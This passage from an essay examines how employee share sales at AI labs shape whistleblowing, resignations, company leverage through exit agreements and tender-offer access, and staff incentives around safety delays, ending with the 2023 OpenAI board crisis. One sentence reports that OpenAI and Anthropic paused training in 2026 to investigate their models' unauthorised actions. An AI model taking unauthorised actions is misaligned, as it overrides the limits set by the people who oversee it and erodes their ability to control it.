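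Rajgopal's own example of silence concerned jobs more than shares. He said that 5,300 employees were involved in the Wells Fargo fake-accounts scandal and that nobody spoke up for fear of losing their job, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). He overstated the silence, because some former employees say the bank dismissed them after they called its ethics line, but their accounts support his point that staff feared for their jobs.

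Experimental evidence bears more directly on selling. In *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) compared managers holding restricted stock, which they could not freely sell, with managers holding unrestricted stock. When a large reward for reporting was available, the restricted group was more likely than the unrestricted group to blow the whistle. Without such a reward, restricted stock could make whistleblowing less effective.

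The second condition is the relevant one for AI staff. Under US law, someone who reports a securities violation can receive a large reward, but a warning that a model is dangerous earns nothing unless it also reveals such a violation. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that being able to sell shares helps. However, the managers in it were responding to a hypothetical case, and none of them had millions of dollars at stake.

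In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 people to imagine holding options that would vest either soon or much later, and that were either profitable or worthless at the current price. When vesting was near, participants were more willing to report fraud if the options were profitable than if they were worthless, and the reverse was true when vesting was far off.

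The first result looks odd because people with profitable options have more to lose. One explanation is that they wanted to stop the fraud before it destroyed the company. Another is that some apparently meant to sell their stock before reporting the fraud, which would be illegal insider trading. Half of the participants who held stock options in real life said they would sell their stock, given the chance, if they discovered fraud.

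If employees want to sell their shares before speaking out, that fits the idea that cash makes them freer to speak. But a private lab decides when its staff can sell, so an employee who wants her money first may have to keep quiet for months. She may also face a fraud claim if she sells while knowing about a serious danger that the buyers are unaware of.

Whether a company is listed may change the effect of vesting. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) found that people at private companies were more willing to blow the whistle when their restricted stock vested sooner, while at public companies longer vesting went with more whistleblowing. Taken at face value, this supports OpenAI's decision to drop its vesting cliff and implies that Anthropic's listing reversed the effect there. But one study with opposite results in two groups is weak evidence, and staff may still be unable to sell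 vested shares.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found in a laboratory experiment that financial rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken people's other motives. But participants earned the reward by reporting, whereas a tender offer pays employees whether or not they speak out.

### Windfalls and quitting

Lotteries offer a cleaner test of what unconditional money does, because chance decides who receives it. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist, Notowidigdo and Östling, 2017) compared Swedish lottery players who won larger prizes with similar players who won less or nothing. Winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1.1% of the prize. At that rate, the researcher's $2.6 million would reduce her earnings by about $29,000 a year, a small change for someone on an AI lab's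 pay.

Inheritances seem to have larger effects. *The Carnegie Conjecture* (Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, 1993) used US tax records to find that a single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000. But heirs often know the money is coming, and a death in the family can change their plans for reasons unrelated to the money.

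Both studies measure whether people work less, but an AI researcher who resigns over safety will usually take another job. Her earnings fall if she moves to a university or a charity, but they may not change if she moves to a rival lab, in which case a study of earnings would miss her resignation. Still, the Swedish result suggests that windfalls rarely make people leave careers they like, and many AI researchers like theirs very much.

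Inventors at companies going public resemble AI staff more closely, both in their work and in where their money comes from. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared US technology companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and then withdrew, and found that skilled inventors were more likely to leave the companies that listed. Being able to sell shares may have freed them to leave, but a listing also changes how a company is run and what research it funds. The inventors also need not have left over safety concerns. If a tender offer works the same way, it will make leaving easier for staff who simply want to move on as well as for those worried about safety.

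### Dissent that leaves with the people

Even if cash helps worried staff to resign, their departure may make the company less careful. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that the members who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the people whose complaints would have been most useful. At an AI lab, these might be risk evaluators, who advise on or decide whether a model is safe to release. Their replacements may be less worried about the risks, since they were willing to join after hearing why the evaluators left.

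Staff who stay can get results. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps in 2026, partly in response to the July letter, to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on Slack messages to describe another internal dispute that staff won. Coxon had much more publicity than most people who leave, but according to Grayson, he told his Stanford audience in November that he still felt he was "shouting into the wind".

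But Hirschman also saw that complaints are more effective when the people making them could leave. Coxon said at the same event that the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" to avoid a mass exodus of staff. If he is right, managers already fear departures enough to talk about slowing down, but not enough to do it. Share sales could make the threat of leaving more credible and help staff win real concessions, provided that most of the worried staff use their financial security to argue rather than to leave. Coxon thinks that protest inside companies achieves less than political organising, and on that view little was lost when he left.

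If staff were freer to speak out, managers might tell them less. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager who discovers a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who can then fix it or report it to the authorities. If the reward for reporting is very large, the manager expects a report and keeps the defect to herself, so nobody fixes it. A lab whose researchers could all afford to resign and talk might likewise share its worst test results with only a few trusted people. The risk is probably smaller with share sales, because staff get the money whether or not they report anything, and a lab can't easily hide test results from the researchers who run the tests.

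## Can a company use access to the next sale to keep staff quiet?

Once an employee has her money from a share sale, the company cannot easily take it back. But if the company holds a sale every year or so, it can still decide whether she takes part in the next one.

A private company that holds regular share sales can let staff who keep quiet take part and shut out a critic. It could also limit the critic to selling fewer shares, make her sell months after everyone else, or offer her a worse price, all without taking away any of her shares. A company that never holds sales has no such power, because none of its staff, critical or loyal, can sell before it lists.

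An OpenAI employee has few other ways to sell her shares. Some staff at private companies find their own buyers, but OpenAI controls those deals too. It warned investors in August 2025 that any transfer of its shares without its written consent would be void.

Suppose the researcher with $0.5 million in savings and $20 million in vested shares resigns, giving up her unvested shares. Assume again that she has logarithmic utility and thinks the shares are equally likely to double or become worthless. If she cannot sell, her savings and shares are worth as much to her as $4.5 million in safe cash (√(40.5 × 0.5)). If she can sell $4 million of shares and keep $2.6 million after tax, they are worth as much as $10.4 million (√(35.1 × 3.1)). Being excluded from the sale would therefore cost her the equivalent of $5.9 million, more than twice the cash she would have received, because that cash would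 protect her against losing almost everything.

Someone who can't take part in a company's share sales has no access to lose by speaking out. Andrew Ho had to wait for a listing to sell his shares, whatever he said about the company. He wrote publicly that OpenAI's valuation could plausibly fall by half, even though he told Roytburg that his shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

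On 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested shares.

Five days later, Vox published the documents. Staff had 60 days after leaving to sign a release or lose their vested shares, but in two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. One person asked for two more weeks to review it and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

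When another former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new documents with a different threat. Unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale the company arranged. He could keep his shares, but he might not be able to sell them for years. The company could carry out this threat and still say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's vested shares.

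The founding documents of the company that held the staff's shares also let OpenAI choose who took part in tender offers and reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero. So a current employee, too, could have lost shares she had already earned if she spoke out and was dismissed.

OpenAI could also force former staff to sell their shares to it at "fair market value". A sale at market price would have given a worried employee the cash she wanted. But staff had told the US tax authority that their grants were worth $0 when they received them, and some feared the company would set the price at that figure. OpenAI said it had never cancelled vested shares or required anyone to sell for nothing, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

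### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to be free to criticise the company later. By refusing, he risked losing shares worth about $2 million, according to TIME. He estimated that they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

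If $2 million was 85% of their wealth, Kokotajlo's family would have had about $350,000 left. That is a loss of 1.90 on the log scale, or between two and three halvings. The researcher would lose more (4.11) in a collapse before her first sale, but a collapse is only a risk, whereas Kokotajlo expected to lose his shares as a direct result of his decision.

Piper reported that the former employee had to surrender the money, while OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested shares. Both can be right, because he believed he had given up the shares, but OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel them in May, less than 60 days after he left. Whether he has since sold any of them is not public.

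His refusal shows that the threat did not work on everyone. Vox found that most former employees signed the agreement, although we can't tell how many of them had criticism to make. Some may have seen no reason to risk millions of dollars for a freedom they didn't plan to use, but the agreement would still have bound them if they changed their minds later.

### Lower caps for people who left

OpenAI treated former staff worse than current staff in its share sales. It had held three rounds by June 2024: one in mid-2021, one in spring 2023 and one from November 2023 to March 2024. Former staff typically sold months after current staff. In at least two of the rounds, they could sell up to $2 million of shares, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. At a constant price, a former employee with $20 million of shares would have needed ten rounds to sell them all, while a current employee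 would have needed two.

People who had joined competitors were a third group, who sold in separate deals to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. OpenAI said this protected sensitive information, because the law required it to give all sellers in the same offer the same facts, and past offers had disclosed detailed finances and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. That is a reasonable explanation for separating competitors' staff. OpenAI also said that letting current staff sell first avoided delays and gave it time to learn how much they wanted to sell. Neither reason explains why a former employee's cap should be a fifth of a current employee's.

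These rules applied to people who left quietly as well as to critics, so they mainly made resigning more expensive. OpenAI could have targeted critics through another condition, which required former employees to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI" to take part in a sale.

### The reversals of May and June 2024

Sam Altman apologised the day after Piper's report. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he had not known about the clause. But in April 2023 he had signed the holding company's documents, which contained similar powers. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the clause had been there since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

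In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman in a declaration of lying to staff about what he knew of the company's practices (Fortune, 2025).

On 22 May 2024, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. It also repeated that it would never take away vested shares. These commitments did not remove its power over tender offers. In late May, one former employee asked whether the company would exclude anyone from a sale "under any circumstances", and he had not received an answer when he spoke to CNBC.

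In June, an OpenAI spokesperson said that all "eligible" current and former staff had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed, and that the company didn't expect this to change. The spokesperson didn't mention caps, and the company decided who was eligible. About a week later, OpenAI changed the rules, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

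| Term | Before the changes | After June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to criticise OpenAI | Standard in exit papers, for life | Removed; old promises released unless mutual |
| Vested shares of people who refuse to sign | OpenAI threatened to cancel them | OpenAI says it will not cancel them |
| Cap for former staff | $2m in at least two sales, against $10m for current staff | Same as current staff |
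| Former staff at competitors | Separate deals outside the tender offer | Same treatment as other former staff |
| Forced sale to OpenAI | Allowed at the company's discretion | OpenAI says it will not enforce it |
| More shares offered than buyers want | | Current staff sell first |

The changes removed most of the penalty for leaving but did less to settle whether the company could single someone out. In July, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman to give up any power to stop staff who raised concerns from selling in tender offers. OpenAI repeated in its reply that it would not cancel vested shares, which did not answer the question. It may have thought the June changes had dealt with the matter, but an employee deciding whether to speak out would have wanted a clear promise.

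More people spoke out after OpenAI lifted the agreements. The "Right to Warn" letter appeared within two weeks, and the twelve who backed Musk's case followed the next spring. This is what we'd expect if the agreements had kept people quiet. But the scandal had also angered staff and led journalists to seek them out, so some might have spoken anyway.

### Terms since then

OpenAI's next sale, to SoftBank in late 2024, used the new rules. Fortune (2024) attributes the change to criticism of earlier offers, which had penalised people who joined competitors. Current staff still had priority, but former staff were guaranteed a minimum.

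That priority can greatly reduce how much former staff are able to sell. Suppose current staff want to sell $1.2 billion of shares, former staff want to sell $0.8 billion, and buyers will take $1.6 billion. If everyone's sales are cut by the same proportion, each person sells 80% of what they offered. If current staff go first, they sell everything and former staff sell only half. An employee thinking of resigning might therefore prefer to wait until after the next sale, whether or not she plans to criticise anyone.

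Former staff also took part in OpenAI's sales of October 2025 and August 2026. There is no public breakdown of who applied, who qualified and how much each group sold in either sale, so we don't know whether former staff took part on the same terms as current staff. There is also no publicly known case of OpenAI excluding a critic. That is some reassurance, but people who stayed silent for fear of exclusion would not appear as such cases.

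OpenAI also seems to have made access to charitable giving more equal. In 2024, its "donation rounds", in which staff could give shares to charity, were likely open only to current staff. Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* describes a later email that opened them to former staff too. For someone who plans to give away most of her wealth, exclusion from a donation round could be as effective a threat as exclusion from a sale.

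Less is public about Anthropic. The Information reported in May 2025 that current and former staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, in the company's first buyback. It is unclear whether former staff could sell in the larger offer of early 2026. Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

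Jacob Coxon still held OpenAI shares when he criticised the company in September 2026, so his case is a test of how much the prospect of joining the next sale now keeps staff quiet. He either trusted OpenAI's new rules, expected its listing to let him sell anyway, or didn't care enough about the money to stay quiet.

### What the law protects

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator and longtime whistleblower advocate, wrote to Altman with the same concern. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, according to Press Herald (2024).

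The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone, including private companies, from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the SEC. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards. A company that threatened to bar someone from tender offers for talking to the SEC would very probably break the rule. But the rule only protects reports to the SEC about securities violations, so it wouldn't cover a warning to a newspaper that a model is dangerous. Some safety reports to the SEC could qualify, for example if a lab hid a serious problem from the investors buying its shares.

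California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to retaliate against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the employee shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate reasons to act anyway.

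Excluding a current employee from a sale because she made such a report would probably count as retaliation, although the act doesn't mention share sales. The act covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include risk evaluators but perhaps not a researcher like Coxon who trained models. It doesn't protect public criticism, and its wording leaves unclear whether it covers people who have already left, over whom the company's main remaining leverage is access to sales.

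Other California laws give staff some protection. Employers may not retaliate against staff who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, or use the threat of dismissal to control their politics. The second rule should help a current employee who campaigns for AI regulation. The state also voids most agreements that stop people working for competitors, and one lawyer told CNBC that former OpenAI staff who joined rivals had a plausible argument for a lawsuit over how the company used to treat them. (CNBC's report also mentions a federal ban on such agreements, but a court struck it down before it took effect.) A former employee who joins a rival may therefore have a better legal case against being excluded from a sale than one who criticises the company in the press.

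The rule that would protect staff most directly requires listed companies to open their tender offers to every holder, but it doesn't apply to private companies. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over their shares, and that OpenAI was far from alone in playing "hardball". A former employee could sue if a company broke a contractual promise to include her in a sale, but a term in her share agreement protects her better than an internal policy that the company can rewrite.

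### When regular sales bind more tightly than none

If a company excludes critics from its share sales, employees have more financial reason to stay quiet, even though an excluded critic is no poorer than if the company had never held sales. The size of this added incentive depends on what the employee has already sold.

Suppose the researcher resigns and can then sell 20% of her remaining shares in each of three sales, at a constant price and with 35% tax. The table shows the guaranteed sum she would value as much as her holdings, with and without each sale, on the same assumptions as before.

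| Sale | Cash beforehand | Value to her if excluded | Value to her if she sells | Cost of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.5m | $4.5m | $10.4m | $5.9m |
| Second | $3.1m | $10.4m | $12.6m | $2.2m |
| Third | $5.2m | $12.6m | $13.7m | $1.0m |

Exclusion would cut the value of what she has by 57% before the first sale, 17% before the second and 8% before the third. The company therefore has the most leverage over people who have a lot of vested shares and have never sold any, because they face possible exclusion without the security of cash from an earlier sale.

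A rising share price restores some of the company's leverage. If the shares double after her first sale, exclusion from the second would cost her $6.2 million, slightly more than exclusion from the first. That loss would still be easier to bear, because it would be 30% of what she has rather than 57%, and she would have $3.1 million in cash to live on. If she fears hardship, she is freer to speak out than she would be had there been no sales, but if she mainly dislikes giving up a large gain, she may be less free, because without sales she would have had no such gain to lose.

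The company must also be willing to use its power, or at least leave staff unsure whether it will. Larry Albukerk, who arranges share sales for tech workers, told CNBC that treating leavers as opponents damages morale, because every employee eventually leaves. OpenAI learned this in 2024. Singling out a well-known critic now would probably hurt its recruitment and publicity more than the critic's silence would help it, but a less prominent employee can't count on the same protection.

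Exclusion from a sale also matters less when a listing is near. When OpenAI's staff faced these threats in 2024, no listing was expected soon, and exclusion could have left them unable to sell for many years. With a listing now expected in 2027, a critic excluded from a tender offer could sell after the lock-up ended, if the price held up until then.

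## Does the prospect of a sale give staff a reason to favour faster growth?

An employee who expects to sell shares next month cares about next month's price. If her lab holds back a model for more safety testing and the price falls, she gets less for her shares, even if the delay makes the company more valuable in the long run.

### When a delay pays

Suppose she expects to sell a fraction *s* of her shares at the next sale and keep the rest for many years. The delay would lower the next sale price by *d* and raise the long-run value of the shares by *b*, both as percentages of the current price. She loses *sd* on the shares she sells and gains (1 − *s*)*b* on the shares she keeps, so the delay pays her only if

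(1 − *s*)*b* > *sd*

| Fraction sold | The delay pays if | Long-run gain needed if the sale price falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *b* > 0 | Any gain |
| 20% | *b* > *d*/4 | More than 2.5% |
| 50% | *b* > *d* | More than 10% |

Someone who cannot sell benefits from any delay that raises long-run value. If she sells 20% of her shares, she loses from a delay only if the percentage gain in long-run value is less than a quarter of the percentage fall in the sale price. The researcher with $20 million in vested and $10 million in unvested shares would sell $4 million, or 13% of her total holding, so a long-run gain of just over 1.5% would make up for a 10% fall in the sale price.

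Regular sales add up, however. Suppose investors take three years to recognise what the delay achieved, and she sells a fifth of her remaining shares each year. By then she will have sold about 49% of them at the lower price, so she needs a long-run gain almost as large as the fall to break even. A listing could have a stronger effect. If the researcher sold all her vested shares, two thirds of her holding, once the lock-up ended, the long-run gain would have to be twice the fall.

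These sums understate how much a first sale matters because they count every dollar equally, and the cash from that sale protects her if the shares later become worthless. Suppose again that she has logarithmic utility and $0.5 million in savings, and thinks the shares she keeps are equally likely to double or become worthless. If a delay cut the price in her first sale by 10%, the long-run value would have to rise by about 10%, rather than 1.5%, to compensate her. The required rise would be about 5% for her second sale and about 3% for her third, because she would already have cash from the earlier ones.

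An employee selling shares for the first time would accept the same 10% price cut in that sale if the delay lowered the chance of a collapse from 50% to about 48.4%. She therefore has a good financial reason to support a delay that makes a collapse less likely, but less reason to support one that would only make the company's success a little larger.

The benefit *b* counts only gains to shareholders. If rivals win the lab's customers during the delay, *b* may be negative, in which case an employee with shares loses whether or not she can sell. If the extra testing protects only people outside the company, *b* may be zero. An employee who cannot sell would then have no financial reason to object to the delay, but the prospect of even a small sale would give her one.

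### Why buyers might pay less after a wise delay

The model assumes that buyers pay less for a company whose long-run value has just risen, although fully informed buyers would pay more. The economist Jeremy Stein explained in two papers why real buyers might not pay more. *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (1988) argues that shareholders who cannot see a long-term project's value may sell the company too cheaply to a raider, so managers pursue quick profits to keep the share price up.

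Stein's 1989 paper showed that the problem persists even when investors aren't fooled. They expect managers to inflate current profits and discount the figures accordingly. A manager who didn't inflate hers would seem to run a weaker company, so all managers do it even though nobody gains.

A lab that delays a model to test it may look to outsiders like one whose model doesn't work. If investors expect every lab to release models as soon as it can, they may treat the delay as bad news, and staff who are about to sell would get less for their shares.

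Two features of tender offers probably make this effect weaker than on the stock market. The buyers are often large investors who can question the company, so they are more likely to learn why it delayed. The price also tends to follow the last funding round, which may be months old, so a short delay might not change it. A long delay could still postpone the sale or lead the buyers to withdraw.

### Chief executives about to sell

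Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, tested whether chief executives who are about to sell shares cut long-term investment. They measured the stock and options due to vest in each quarter rather than actual sales, because an executive who privately expects bad news may both sell shares and cut investment for that reason. Companies mostly set vesting dates years in advance, and executives tend to sell when their shares vest.

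The study covered 26,724 quarterly observations of chief executives at US listed companies, using pay data from 2006 to 2010. On average, $785,000 of an executive's stock and options vested in a quarter. An increase of one standard deviation in that amount was associated with $140,000 more in share sales, 16% of the average. It was also associated with a fall in the growth of research and capital spending, equal to 0.2% of the company's total assets a year. For the median company, with assets of $856 million, that was about $1.8 million a year.

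The executives also seem to have told the market about the higher profits that resulted. Analysts raised their earnings forecasts in the same quarter, and companies were more likely to issue positive guidance about profits. Executives concentrated their sales shortly after such guidance.

Edmans and colleagues considered two innocent explanations. Boards might schedule vesting for times when they expect fewer good investments, but the result held when the researchers counted only grants at least two years old, and few boards can forecast a particular quarter that far ahead. Executives might also have cut wasteful projects, but then they should probably have reduced other costs too, and the researchers found no sign of that. The second explanation is harder to rule out, and *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019), a follow-up paper, acknowledges that even a proven link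 between pay and investment cuts would not show that the cuts destroyed value.

Edmans and colleagues cite work by Ladika and Sautner, who found that investment fell after a change in accounting rules led some companies to let options vest early. Edmans and colleagues also cite a survey in which 78% of executives said they would sacrifice long-term value to meet earnings targets.

The effect is real but modest. Edmans and colleagues suggest this is because the executives held an average of $5.7 million in equity that would vest later, about seven times what vested in a typical quarter, so they would have lost heavily by seriously damaging the company. Most AI staff who sell under a 20% cap are in a similar position.

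*Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes short-termism to the horizon of an executive's incentives rather than their size. A tender offer changes both. It reduces an employee's stake in the company, but until the sale closes, it gives her a reason to care about the price on one particular date.

At an AI lab, staff who wanted a higher share price would be unlikely to cut research spending, because investors are paying for rapid research. They would be more tempted to shorten safety testing, or to launch a model before the sale instead of after. There is some evidence of such timing outside AI labs. Edmans and colleagues cite later work showing that chief executives move company news into the months when their equity vests.

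### How much can ordinary staff change?

Unlike a chief executive, who can cut an investment budget, most employees cannot decide whether to delay a model. They therefore have little reason to oppose a delay just to protect their next sale.

Suppose a delay would lower the sale price by 10%, costing the researcher $400,000 on her $4 million of shares. If her support makes the delay one percentage point more likely, it costs her an expected $4,000. That is unlikely to sway someone who earns as much as she does and thinks the model is dangerous. A risk evaluator with the same shares, whose report makes the delay 50 percentage points more likely, would lose an expected $200,000.

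Few people have that much influence. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can also halt a release. Anthropic's IPO prospectus does not make clear who has the final say there. The finding about chief executives therefore applies most directly to senior managers and a few risk evaluators, if they plan to sell.

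Ordinary staff have more influence when they act together, and a tender offer gives them a shared interest. Their shares vest on many different dates, but hundreds of them may sell in the same offer at the same price. If most of a team is looking forward to the sale, a colleague who proposes another month of testing may find little support, even if nobody deliberately opposes a delay.

### Cash and the appetite for risk

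Selling shares could also make people less cautious once they have the money. This argument comes from research on founders. Venture capital funds make most of their profit from one or two companies that grow enormously, so they want every company they back to take large risks. A founder whose wealth is all in one company has good reason to avoid those risks.

Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that investors overcome a founder's reluctance to take risks with an unwritten bargain. She pursues a risky strategy, and in return they let her sell some shares early if the company grows, keep her in her job if it struggles, and help her find a soft landing if it fails.

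In the paper's worked example, a company is worth $33 million on average if its founder plays safe and $50 million if she gambles, but the gamble leaves it worthless half the time. If she gambles, her share is worth $30 million on average, but she dislikes risk so much that she values it only as highly as a guaranteed $12.75 million. If investors also buy $2 million of her shares when the company is doing well, her average payout stays the same, but she values it as highly as a guaranteed $15.2 million. The sale makes her almost $2.5 million better off without costing the investors anything on average.

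Broughman and Wansley stress that the promise of a sale can persuade a founder to take risks. Investors can hint that they will buy her shares only if she pursues rapid growth. Staff at AI labs don't negotiate such bargains individually, but they too can sell only if investors want to buy, which depends on growth.

Cash from an earlier sale could also make failure easier to bear. Suppose the researcher's lab can take a gamble that would either double the share price or make the shares worthless. If she has logarithmic utility, the highest chance of collapse she would accept depends on how much she has already sold.

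| Shares already sold | Highest chance of collapse she would accept |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| $4m | 22% |
| $10m | 29% |
| $20m | 39% |

If she cared only about expected dollars, she would accept any chance of collapse below 50%. Selling all her vested shares raises the highest chance she would accept towards 50%, because on the log scale it removes most of her loss in a collapse but only about half of her gain from a doubling.

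This reasoning applies to dangers that threaten the company alone, such as a ruinous lawsuit or a ban on its main product. The money from a sale would not protect her from an AI catastrophe that killed people or wrecked the economy. Selling therefore gives her no reason to be less careful about that danger, and it lowers what she could earn by taking the risk. A sale might make staff more relaxed about breaking a regulator's rules without making them more relaxed about building a dangerous model. In practice the two may be hard to separate, because many of the rules exist to prevent dangerous models.

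Broughman and Wansley's evidence consists largely of cases. For example, Parker Conrad, founder of the insurance start-up Zenefits, sold $10 million of shares in 2015, months before it emerged that he had created software to help employees skip training that regulators required. But founders of fast-growing companies are both more able to sell shares and more likely to cut corners, so we can't tell from such cases whether selling made anyone more reckless.

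Some evidence suggests the opposite. Edmans and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Salitskiy that links vesting equity to less risk-taking by chief executives. That makes sense before a sale, when an executive wants to protect the price, but the study doesn't show what she does once she has the cash. Broughman and Wansley themselves suggest in a footnote that founders who have cashed out may be more willing to accept oversight, because they need other privileges less.

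### OpenAI's $86 billion sale

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff faced a crisis while a share sale was pending. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of shares, and possibly more, valuing the company at $86 billion, according to The Information. Staff had until early December to decide whether to sell.

On Friday 17 November, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information they now expected either no sale or a lower price. That night the sale appeared safe again, as staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back.

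The attempt failed at first. Before the markets opened on Monday, Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that it had hired both men. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the share sale was now "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. The South China Morning Post reported in *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* that some investors were considering writing down their OpenAI stakes to zero, apparently to pressure the board.

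Meanwhile, staff were signing a letter threatening mass resignations unless the board stepped down. Shontell reported more than 500 signatures on Monday. By Tuesday, at least 725 of about 770 employees (94%) had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023).

The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the board was at first prepared to test whether staff would really quit. OpenAI reinstated Altman late on Tuesday, before the board found out. The share sale soon resumed, and on 1 December Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023) reported that staff would have an extra month to decide whether to sell.

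### Did staff sign for the money?

Staff had a lot to lose. If current staff had sold the whole $1 billion in shares, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, although former staff and investors could also sell. Their remaining shares were also at risk, so even an employee with no plans to sell would have had a strong financial reason to want the company to survive. The pending sale added urgency, because people who had expected cash within weeks might now receive nothing.

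Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, said six months later on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that staff heard early on that either Altman would return with a new board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. By her account, some supported his return because they were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, and others because they loved their team, cared about their work or did not want to lose their jobs.

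Toner was on the losing side, so she had a reason to play down Altman's popularity. But she did not claim money was the main motive, and acknowledged that many people simply wanted to save the company. Platformer, writing from outside the company, similarly said that most staff preferred to work at a conventional start-up, partly because its prospects could make their shares worth millions.

Loyalty clearly mattered to some employees. chelseavoss (2023), an OpenAI employee, wrote on Twitter during the crisis that she felt safe expressing herself to the company's leaders and chose to "continue building with these excellent leaders". One person replied that no OpenAI employee would want to see their stake lose value. Her post doesn't rule out a financial motive, since a person can be loyal to her managers and also want to protect her shares.

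Loyalty to Altman is a poor explanation for why two of the most senior signatories signed the letter. Both gave evidence in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and had accused him in a memo to the board of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he later signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said Altman had been "creating chaos" and had sometimes deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

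Sutskever's explanation fits several motives. Saving the company would have saved its research, his colleagues' jobs and the value of everyone's shares. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it did not have to decide why staff had signed.

Staff had a reason to object that was unrelated to money, because the board had barely explained why it removed Altman. In their letter, they complained that the board had provided no evidence for its allegations, according to PYMNTS. Emmett Shear, the board's newly appointed interim chief executive, said the way it had removed Altman had "seriously damaged our trust" and promised an investigation. Altman testified in 2026 that the board had told him little beyond its claim that he had not been forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026).

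Toner later gave specific reasons. She said Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund and had given inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Two executives had also sent the directors screenshots to support their complaints about him. Most staff knew none of this when they signed. They could see the harm in removing Altman, but the board had given them almost no evidence of a benefit, so even employees without shares might have signed.

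Staff were also hearing Altman's side of the dispute. According to Piedmont Exedra, Natasha McCauley, another director who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that board members had received reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and saying "There's been an evil coup".

Staff also faced pressure from colleagues. Once 500 people had signed, anyone who refused risked standing out if Altman returned. Toner said people were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change his position. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, still refused to sign, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

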